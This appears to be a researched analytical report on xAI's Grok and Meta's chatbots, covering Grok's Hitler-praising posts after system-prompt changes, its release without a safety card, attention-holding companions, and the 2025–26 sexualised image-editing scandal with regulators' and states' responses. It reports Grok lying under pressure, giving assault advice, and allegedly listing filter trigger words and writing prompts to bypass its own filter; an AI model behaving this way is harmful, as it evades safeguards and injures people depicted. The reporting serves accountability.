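Meta also has not given its safety staff everything they asked for in 2024. They wanted parents to be able to turn off generative AI. The controls announced in October 2025 would let parents turn off the characters, but the Associated Press (2025) noted that the assistant would stay on. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents can now see the topics of a week's conversations, but not the conversations themselves. This feature arrived 25 months after the employees' messages about the refusal, and only for families that set up supervision.

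The New Mexico order could keep pressure on Meta after public interest fades. Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that Meta must file written accounts of its compliance twice a year for five years. However, Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) points out that the order protects only children in that state and sets no deadline for introducing the safeguards. Meta has said it will appeal.

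## How xAI made Grok less filtered

Unlike Meta, which hid its looser rules, xAI advertised that its chatbot, Grok, would answer questions others wouldn't. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years behind the leading developers. People use Grok through its own app and website, and it also replies in public to posts on X, the social network Musk bought in 2022.

xAI was so open about its policy that it almost certainly knew it was departing from other developers' practice. It is harder to tell which of the later harms resulted from the policy and which from carelessness in carrying it out.

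### The promise of 2023

In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised that the model would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and advised people who hate humour not to use it. The company said it wanted to make AI tools useful to people of all political views and to empower users "subject to the law". It also promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. So xAI accepted these two limits but objected to many restrictions on lawful uses that did not risk catastrophe.

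xAI chose to make Grok less filtered, apparently on principle, though the choice was also good marketing for a latecomer. Some of the filtering xAI objected to had little to do with safety. For example, ChatGPT responded to Fortune (2023) that it wouldn't answer questions about political bias, a refusal that doesn't seem to have protected anyone. Rejecting refusals like that is the easiest of xAI's decisions to defend.

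However, xAI didn't specify in its 2023 announcement which refusals it would remove. Twenty-one months later, its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) admitted that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crime. xAI hadn't defended such help in the announcement, and its own limit, the law, seems to exclude it. This therefore looks more like xAI neglecting the safeguards it had promised to build than acting on principle.

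### The posts of July 2025

xAI steers the version of Grok on X largely by editing its system prompt. Such edits had already embarrassed the company twice in 2025. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, sets out both incidents and xAI's explanations. In February users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, said it would publish its prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit them without review.

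In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 6 July xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, the day Fortune (2025) reported the change, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. According to Jewish Insider, it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him.

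xAI did not blame the new instruction. Its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, is that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back some old instructions. These told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. In a hateful thread, Grok therefore continued in the same tone. xAI took the bot offline after 16 hours, deleted the old instructions and apologised. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, later told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple" and had left the underlying model unaffected.

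The timing slightly supports this account, because the update came only hours before the worst posts, while the published instruction had been in force for more than a day. But outsiders couldn't check the rest of the account. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the lines xAI blamed were not among the prompts it had published, so despite its promise of openness in May, xAI had not published all of Grok's instructions.

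Willison also relays Ian Bicking's objection that a change of prompt shouldn't be enough to unlock such behaviour and that other developers' models would have resisted it. xAI's own card gives this some support, reporting that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt contained xAI's refusal policy. If a model's restraint depends so heavily on its prompt, a mistake in the prompt can remove much of it. However, the July posts came from Grok 3, so the card is only indirect evidence.

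Musk partly blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. In The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether mass prodding by users or flawed instructions had caused the rants. By xAI's account, both did, because the instructions told Grok to copy users' tone. But Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for, so users can't be entirely to blame.

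### An accident under a chosen policy

Nobody has shown that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. Still, somebody at xAI had presumably written the old instructions on purpose, for a bot that the company wanted to be provocative. One could argue from this that xAI had rejected the lesson, because a company that wants a provocative bot knows that some of the bot's output will go too far and accepts this in advance.

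That argument is too broad, because it would also mean that the maker of a fast car chose every brake failure. A company with the same policy and ordinary care probably wouldn't have had the same accident. xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, tested Grok's instructions to find which ones had caused them, and published those lines late on 11 July. It could have run similar tests before the update by showing Grok a few hateful threads and reading its replies.

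The posts therefore count as a failure to learn a lesson about testing. After February and May, xAI knew that a line or two in the prompt could spoil Grok's public answers. It seems to have concluded only that staff shouldn't edit the prompt without permission, and its new review didn't stop an update elsewhere in the code from changing Grok's instructions. Lim insisted that xAI evaluates its updates extensively before release. If so, either the evaluation missed this problem or the update bypassed the evaluation. She also said xAI had added more tests.

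Training a model to be provocative makes such accidents more likely, so a developer that does this needs to test more than its rivals do. If xAI kept the same policy and the same tests and had a second accident of the same kind, it could no longer plausibly call that accident a failure to learn.

xAI kept the policy. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the company removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but that Grok 4's prompt contained it. A revised version required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. By 15 July, a week after the posts, xAI had restored an earlier prompt with the permission in it.

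That date comes from a New York Times analysis, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the prompt. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them, though Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. A business version without these instructions answered much more neutrally.

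xAI restored the permission deliberately, and the best explanation is that it disagreed with the restriction, because Musk had complained for weeks that Grok repeated the views of the mainstream press. The choice wasn't obviously reckless, since xAI had traced the Hitler posts to other lines. The analysis undermines xAI's claim to political neutrality, but a slant on taxes is a different fault from praise of Hitler, and developers have no settled safety norm for how a chatbot should discuss taxes.

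### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) notes that Musk and his team never mentioned them in an hour-long demonstration. They also released the model without a system card, although xAI had promised in Seoul the year before to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed and got no answer.

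The best-known critics worked for competitors. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked at a rival, but that competition wasn't the issue. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that OpenAI and Google had problems too (both had published cards late), but said they at least did something to assess safety before release, while xAI did not.

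Their employers stood to gain if customers distrusted xAI, but anyone could verify that there was no card. Marks had less evidence for his claim that xAI had done no testing, because he couldn't see what the company did internally. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the claim was false and that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Shortly after the launch, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, came across the viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up Musk's opinions. xAI adjusted the prompts. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure things like knowledge of weapons and wouldn't have caught either fault, so Hendrycks may well have been right that xAI ran such tests. But the faults suggest that xAI had done little testing of ordinary conversation, since one-line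 questions exposed them.

xAI published the model card on 20 August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, although it contained the kind of result that outsiders would want before a release. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 answered 60% to 71% of questions correctly, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI had added filters against biological and chemical weapons. With its safeguards running, Grok 4 answered almost none of the questions it should have refused, even when the testers used jailbreaks. It did worse on a test of honesty under pressure, lying on 43% of questions, and it completed 14% of a set of malicious tasks.

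These figures describe the product that customers were using in August, so they don't establish what xAI had measured by 9 July or which safeguards it had in place then. Barak said in July that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and methods of suicide, which could be true of the July product even if the August results are accurate. Microsoft's product page *Grok 4* reports that Microsoft's own tests found the model less aligned than the other models in the same range, with lower scores on safety and jailbreaks. This finding is more persuasive than a competitor's would be, because Microsoft sells access to the model and had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

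xAI chose to leave out the card. It knew the norm and had signed up to it, and it produced a card in six weeks. No one at the company is on record as objecting to cards on principle, so xAI more likely decided that the card wasn't worth delaying a major launch. It may also have lacked the staff to write one in time, but it could have afforded to hire a few more people, given what it spent on training the model.

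xAI's later publications support this reading. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, says the company evaluated that model before releasing it. Cards followed for Grok 4.1 in November and for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has sections on child safety, self-harm and sycophancy. By then the law was also a factor, although xAI had resumed the practice months before it issued a new safety framework in December 2025. In that framework, its policy for handling severe risks, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's law on transparency in frontier AI.

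xAI made an exception to its safety framework the first time the framework was really tested. The framework, from August 2025, set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie in an honesty test. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI announced a coding model the following week with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the result didn't matter much because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant, which may be true.

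xAI's views on refusals have changed much less. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says the company trains the model to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, "without over-refusing" controversial ones. The card for Grok 4.5 calls its safeguards "non-intrusive". xAI could evidently publish safety results and keep its objection to filters, so that objection doesn't explain why Grok 4 had no card.

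### Companions and the "spicy" setting

xAI also began to offer sexual content during 2025. The fullest account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They date the change to the spring of 2025, around the time Musk left his government post and became a constant presence at xAI's offices. They drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. The Post says some of its sources asked for anonymity, while Dodds, in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, counts at least seven anonymous former employees. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment.

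The reporters' claims rest on evidence of very different strength:

| What the Post reported | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|
| Staff received a waiver about working with sexual and violent material | A copy of the waiver and two former employees |
| xAI instructed its companions to hold users' attention | Instructions that the Post obtained, including source code it verified |
| Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok | Two unnamed people |
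| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, against dozens at rivals | Two unnamed people |
| Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management about sexual images of children and celebrities | Two unnamed people |
| xAI dropped its advice that staff skip sexual material when reviewing content | Three unnamed people for the old advice, two for the change |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone | One unnamed worker's estimate |

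xAI instructed Ani, a flirtatious companion in the style of Japanese animation, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions suggested adding a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. xAI plainly designed these characters to keep people talking, so the decision counts as a choice, and the most likely reason is gain. The unnamed sources' account of "user active seconds" fits this, but the written evidence is enough without it.

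It is less clear that xAI broke a norm here. Many adults want erotic fiction, and a company that supplies it to them isn't necessarily unsafe. The stronger objection is the one Barak made in July 2025, that the companions tried to amplify the worst existing problems with emotional dependence. Developers' practices in this area were still new, since OpenAI didn't add tests for emotional reliance until October. But a developer could see without a test that a character who demands adoration might encourage dependence.

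Grok's image and video generator also had a "spicy" setting. Business Insider (2025) reported in September that some xAI workers had come across sexual material at work, including AI-generated images of child abuse. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told the publication that a company will face more grey areas if it doesn't draw a hard line against unpleasant content. Her point applies better to the setting than to the companions, because a generator that allows some nudity has to determine whether the person shown is real and whether she is an adult, while one that blocks all nudity only has to recognise it. xAI took on the harder task with a tiny safety team, if the Post's sources are right.

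### Image editing on X

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could have Grok alter a picture. Users soon asked it to put real women into tiny bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok often complied. Some of the images appeared to show children.

The danger was well known by then. Most large developers had strict limits on altering pictures of real people, and several had pledged to the White House in 2024 to prevent this misuse. X users had complained about Grok undressing women in images since at least June 2025, when one post about it drew more than 27 million views. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that no other image-editing service worked like Grok.

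It is less clear what the people who approved the December release knew. If the two unnamed sources are right, X's management had been told of the danger in meetings and messages. But two people also told the Post that X's safety teams had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. That resembles OpenAI's failure before the Hugging Face break-in, and it means the warnings may never have reached xAI's product managers. Three senior leaders responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, which may have made the problem worse. However, the complaints on X were public, and Musk controlled both companies.

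In January, xAI first limited image generation to paying accounts, which critics called charging for abuse. X then announced that it and the Grok app would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal. The Post found that Americans could still make these edits in the app. If xAI could block them in one country, leaving them available in another was a policy choice.

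The evidence supports different verdicts for images of children and images of adults. xAI's August 2025 model card lists child sexual exploitation as something Grok must refuse and describes a filter against abuse material, so the company had accepted that norm. It then released a tool on a network that usually checks pictures against a database of known illegal images, where a newly edited picture has no match. The best explanation for the images of children is therefore incompetence, which was negligent if managers had received the warnings.

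xAI's decision to allow sexual material involving adults was calculated. The company had relaxed its approach to such material over the previous months, released the tool after public complaints, and left part of it running in the United States after the scandal. It also had something to gain. Average daily downloads of Grok's app rose by 72% in the first 19 days of January from the same period in December. Musk was clearly not embarrassed by the attention, and he boasted about the app's rankings while the criticism continued. The rise in downloads came after the decision, so it can't prove that xAI made the decision to gain users.

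Musk has denied that xAI allows illegal images. He said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal because it follows each country's law, and that he knew of no naked images of minors. When "adversarial hacking" of prompts produces something unexpected, he said, xAI fixes it at once. Knobloch reports in *Media report* that X spoke of "isolated cases" and a security failure it had since fixed, but that Grok went on producing such images. Blaming hackers is unconvincing because a user who asked Grok to change a woman's clothes was using an editing tool in the ordinary way. If the former worker's estimate is even roughly right, Grok was fulfilling most such requests months before the scandal.

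xAI's appeal to the law deserves more respect, because the company has been fairly consistent about it. In its 2023 announcement, it already named the law as the limit on what users could do. Someone who distrusts private censorship could sincerely believe that a developer should add no further limits, and on that view the partial block in January was the policy working as intended. But Musk objects to censorship because he says "woke" models hide the truth, and blocking a faked picture of a real woman undressed hides no truth. The principle also makes her protection depend on the law where the user is. Musk may still believe in it, but he began to apply it to these images only after they caused an outcry.

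xAI has since advertised for more safety staff. One of the jobs is to build models that detect abuse and threats to children, which is work that xAI could have done before December.

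## What regulators, buyers and critics achieved against Grok

Advocacy groups warned about Grok's image generator months before the scandal of December 2025 and January 2026. In August 2025, four months before xAI built image editing into X, a coalition of 16 groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of all 50 states to investigate the "spicy" setting, but xAI kept it. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform* lists the harms the groups feared, including blackmail and abuse of domestic violence survivors.

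xAI already knew the norm against such images, so another warning could have taught it little. The scandal is a better test of remedies that compel or penalize a developer, such as bans, investigations, lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. Some of these brought changes on X within days, but Grok's standalone app changed much later, and mostly country by country.

### How many images Grok made

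According to the most quoted estimate, by the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including some 23,000 depicting children.

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted and used an AI tool to help classify them. The counts in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* include 12,995 sexualised pictures, or 65% of the sample. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled both numbers up to the full total:

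4.6 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million

4.6 million × 101 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 23,000

The estimate for children is based on so few pictures that, from sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Sampling error for the 3 million estimate is only about 1%, and the definition of a sexualized image matters far more. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, which would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. It also couldn't tell who had consented.

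The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of victims. It also leaves out all the images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, so it may well understate how many sexual images Grok produced.

Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. But other researchers got broadly similar results to CCDH's on Grok. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of Grok's pictures for the New York Times and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the pictures Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more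 than 20,000 images. It also reported that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That is about four times CCDH's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and doesn't seem to be limited to sexualised pictures.

Although the three groups used different definitions, their results were all between 41% and 65%, so a total in the low millions is fairly reliable, but the number of children is much less certain.

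Conger and colleagues also found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared the bikini picture, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Musk was advertising the feature to his followers as the trend took off, though he may not have started it.

### What followed each pressure

The table pairs the main pressures with the next change that xAI or X is known to have made.

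| Date | Pressure | Change that followed | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sixteen groups asked officials to investigate the "spicy" setting | None known | |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain itself | 8 or 9 January: X limited Grok's image tools to paying users | X only |
| 9 to 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Ofcom and California opened investigations | 14 January: X stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in revealing clothing, and xAI announced a wider block "where it's illegal" | The first on X everywhere, the second in some countries |
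| Late January | The EU opened an investigation | No decision by early December | |
| Early February | Reuters retested Grok and still got sexualised images | xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions | |
| June | WIRED found explicit fakes of famous women on Grok's site | xAI removed the links WIRED had found | Those pages |
| July | xAI faced a Minnesota law with penalties of up to $500,000 per use | xAI sued, and said it would disable image editing for users there | Minnesota |
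| By October | Ofcom continued its investigation | xAI blocked pornography in the Grok app, and X tightened its age checks | UK |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sued | The company defended its safeguards | |
| December | The EU ban on nudification tools took effect | Too early to tell | EU |

The bans in Indonesia and Malaysia probably did not cause the limit to paying users. AP describes the limit as a response to the bans, but X introduced it on 8 or 9 January, before the two countries blocked Grok over the following weekend. Ofcom's deadline and the general outcry fit the timing better. The bans could have contributed to the stricter rule of 14 January, since Indonesia is one of X's largest markets, behind the United States and Japan, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk’s X Probed By UK Over Grok’s Thousands Of Sexualised Images*. But so much else happened that week that nobody outside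 the company can isolate the bans' effect.

The limit to paying users satisfied hardly anyone. A spokesman for the British prime minister said it merely turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service", and that X had shown it "can move swiftly when it wants to". The timing supports his second point, since X imposed the limit about a week after Ofcom first contacted it and could have done so before the launch.

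Ofcom has the best claim to have caused a particular change. While gathering evidence, it discovered that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X. It raised the problem, and X changed the service. This was a success for a regulator with the power to demand internal information, since an outsider might never have found the gap. However, the investigation had started over a different problem.

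In October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law over the fake images. The possible penalties include a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The prospect of such a fine may have helped to produce the October changes, although Ofcom had not imposed one.

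### Why X changed before the app

The pressure changed Grok's behaviour on X, at least in part. After 14 January, Grok's public account there mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though Conger and colleagues found that it would still dress them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Later that month, when it announced a letter from several attorneys general, the North Carolina Department of Justice accepted that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images.

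The app and website kept making sexual images in private. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates products for families, found in January that it was still fairly easy to get revealing fakes from Grok with a free account. In February, Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs had not consented, and it still produced sexualised pictures of them, as NDTV later reported. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) summarises the WIRED investigation from June. Virginia's investigators say they could still make such images shortly before the state sued in November.

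One explanation is that images on X were public. Victims found them under their own posts, and researchers could count them. A picture made in the app may be seen only by the user, so it is less likely to cause a scandal, but it can do the same harm if the user shares it. In January the Internet Watch Foundation, which identifies child abuse material in Britain, reported finding criminal images of children on the dark web that were allegedly made with Grok.

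Legal pressure also centered on X. Ofcom opened its investigation into X as a platform. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, including X, and those duties don't obviously cover a chatbot's own app. A company that wanted to satisfy regulators with the least effort would have fixed X first and left the app alone, which is roughly what xAI did until the British changes.

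xAI's explanation is that users keep changing their tactics and it keeps adjusting its safeguards. This is plausible up to a point, because no image filter catches everything, but it doesn't account for a block that applies only in some countries.

### Changing the law country by country

Because xAI takes local law as its limit, legislatures should have more influence over Grok than critics do. The January block worked this way. The British restrictions on the app went further by stopping UK users from viewing, making or sharing pornography with Grok, and xAI also barred companions such as Ani from sexually explicit conversation.

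Minnesota passed a law against tools that let people alter a picture of a real person to expose intimate parts of the body, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. xAI sued the state's attorney general in July 2026 to block the law. Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*, reports that a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, but the Eighth Circuit appeals court granted one on 2 October while it considers the case.

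xAI argues that the law is "overbroad" and could punish companies over harmless images. There is something to this, because a company facing $500,000 per use might prefer to remove the whole feature than risk a few mistakes. xAI said it would do exactly that and disable image editing for everyone in Minnesota, including people who want to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph. But its complaint also undermines the idea that nothing more could be done about the app. Faced with a large enough penalty, xAI had a blunt but complete remedy available for a whole state.

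The federal Take It Down Act, which became enforceable in May 2026, requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, when the person shown asks. This helps a victim who has found the picture, but it does not shut down the tool that made it.

The European Commission first ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, then opened an investigation in January. It had not decided the case by 3 December, when the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) complained in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* about the lack of enforcement. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

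She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected that X had to include it in its assessment. If she's right, X had neglected a legal duty before the scandal began. A proper assessment would have forced staff to write down what the image tool could do, which might have helped the warnings inside X reach somebody at xAI. Still, a company that can call child abuse material a low risk could presumably have written the same about Grok, so the duty works only if the regulator is willing to challenge what the company writes.

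The new EU ban applies to AI tools for making such images, so it should be easier to use against the standalone app. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule when it hadn't enforced its existing one. Her objection is fair for X but weaker for the app, which the older law may not cover.

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, and Oregon's, Dan Rayfield, sued SpaceX, X and xAI in separate but coordinated cases. Theirs were the first American states to sue over Grok's images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In January, California had threatened to sue. It demanded that xAI confirm within five days what it was doing to stop, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Department of Justice).

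Jones accuses xAI of choosing not to follow an industry norm for its own gain. He claims that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) gives Virginia's main allegations. Musk pressed staff to loosen restrictions on the image tool while xAI trailed its rivals. X laid off about half of its trust and safety engineers in November 2025, a month before the launch. When X limited image editing to subscribers, its revenue from purchases in the mobile app rose 18% in one day. Virginia also cites published instructions in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and explained that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a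 child.

AP notes that both complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism. For example, the claim that xAI's safety team had two or three members matches what unnamed sources told the Washington Post, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm it. Virginia's investigators added their own evidence. According to the complaint, Grok turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without asking about consent. It also says that when a filter stopped one request, Grok listed the words that had triggered it and generated other prompts that got through. If a trial confirms this, it will be hard to keep blaming users for defeating the safeguards.

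Another of Virginia's allegations fits its theory less well. Between September and December 2025, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house. Police initially couldn't use more than 90% of them because xAI had left out basic data about users and their locations. Incomplete reports don't attract customers, so this looks more like a badly run safety operation than a selling point. It supports the view that xAI chose its policy on adult images but was incompetent at protecting children.

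### Suing over broken promises

Both states sued under consumer protection law, so their central argument is that the companies deceived their users. X had said it had "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. In January it announced that it was stopping edits of real people in revealing clothing, but users could still make them in the app. Virginia argues that such statements were false and that both subscribers and free users relied on them. The City of Baltimore (2026) had similarly argued in March that the company's rules were deceptive because Grok's own output broke them.

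This approach worked for New Mexico against Meta. It's harder to use against xAI, because a buyer who chose Grok for its "spicy" answers can hardly claim to have expected strict filters. Virginia's two arguments are also in tension, because it's hard to describe a feature as hidden when the company openly markets it.

Jones can answer that xAI openly offered nudity but never advertised nudity without consent. His best evidence is probably the January announcement, because it contained a specific promise that reporters could check within days. The older marketing is more useful for showing what xAI wanted.

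However, a win on deception alone might not fix the image tool. xAI could in principle end the deception by dropping its claim of zero tolerance and continue the same practices, although few companies would want to publish that change. This is presumably why the states also ask the courts to order an end to the practices themselves.

Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, up to $1,000 per violation for the cost of investigating, and the profits the companies made. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation, which Virginia has left for trial. If the court counted 75,000 violations, the number the New Mexico jury found against Meta, the $2,500 penalty would come to $187.5 million. If it counted each of the 986,624 downloads of the Grok app in Virginia from January 2025 to September 2026, the penalty would come to about $2.5 billion.

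In its reply, xAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok either. It said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. It told Gantert that automated systems check every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards. The company wants people who make such material prosecuted.

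That account is more credible for images of children than for images of adults, which users had obtained in January without any special trick. Virginia also says that the companies had a chance to avoid the lawsuit but declined to sign a written assurance that they would comply with the law. Their refusal proves little, because lawyers often advise against signing anything that resembles an admission.

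xAI has been pressing its view in court as well. In July it sued a South Carolina man who faces criminal charges, alleging that he used Grok to make child abuse material in breach of its terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over its own system's output. By November the company was suing at least two people, while more than a dozen had sued it over images of themselves. Against one of them, the British politician Jess Asato, it argues that obviously fictitious AI images cannot breach anyone's privacy. It's an awkward position for a company that also says such images have no place in its product.

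### Users, app stores and money

Grok didn't obviously lose users over the scandal. Downloads rose sharply in January, and on 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, boasted that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, around the same time would have drawn people to X anyway.

Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users in the last quarter of 2025. A comparable figure from late 2026 would be more informative than the January spike, because people who came to try the image tool may have left within weeks. The early numbers do show that bad publicity can work as advertising for a less filtered product, since a list of the shocking things it will do partly describes what the company sells.

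Apple and Google had more power over the app than any regulator, because they could have removed it from their stores worldwide. Both companies' rules prohibit apps that make such images, and both had removed similar apps from small developers. Engadget reported on 22 January that Grok was still in both stores, despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other organisations, and that neither company had answered its questions. They may have pressed xAI in private, but they did not publicly enforce their rules against it.

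Advertisers matter more to X than to the Grok app, which makes its money mainly from subscriptions. In 2024 X sued advertisers that it accused of organising a boycott, which may have made others reluctant to leave publicly. In the most serious cases, British law lets Ofcom ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, but this case was still far from that stage by October.

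Investors showed little sign of alarm. On 6 January, at the height of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Most of that money was probably committed before anyone had heard of the images, so the announcement is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the scandal. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February is better evidence, but Musk ran both companies, so SpaceX was hardly an independent buyer. French prosecutors suspect that he encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, but nobody has proved this.

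Lawsuits can also worry investors who don't care about deepfakes, because the penalties may be open-ended. In an October securities filing, SpaceX had to tell investors that Virginia was considering legal action.

### Safety ratings

Grok and its developer, xAI, received close to the lowest possible marks in two well-known ratings. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Testers using accounts for ages 13 to 17 found that teenagers could reach adult companions by lying about their age, and that a companion meant for children drifted into explicit content in long conversations. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on their safety practices, gave xAI a D in July 2025 and a failing grade in its summer 2026 index.

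Common Sense Media had joined the coalition that asked for an investigation in August 2025, so it was hardly neutral when it published its rating, though anyone could repeat its tests. The Future of Life Institute is harder to accuse of hostility to Musk, who gave it $10 million in its early years.

Neither rating had a visible effect by itself. The British restrictions on sexual talk with companions match one of Common Sense Media's complaints, but they came nine months later, during Ofcom's investigation. A rating has an effect only if somebody acts on it. Parents might, if they see it. An app store could refuse to list an app with the lowest rating as suitable for teenagers, but Apple's store listed Grok as suitable for ages 13 and over at the time Common Sense Media published its rating. A government could make a passing grade a condition of its contracts.

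### The US government as a customer

The Defense Department, the largest customer in the United States, did business with xAI despite the controversies over Grok. In July 2025, less than a week after Grok praised Hitler, the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the department's networks.

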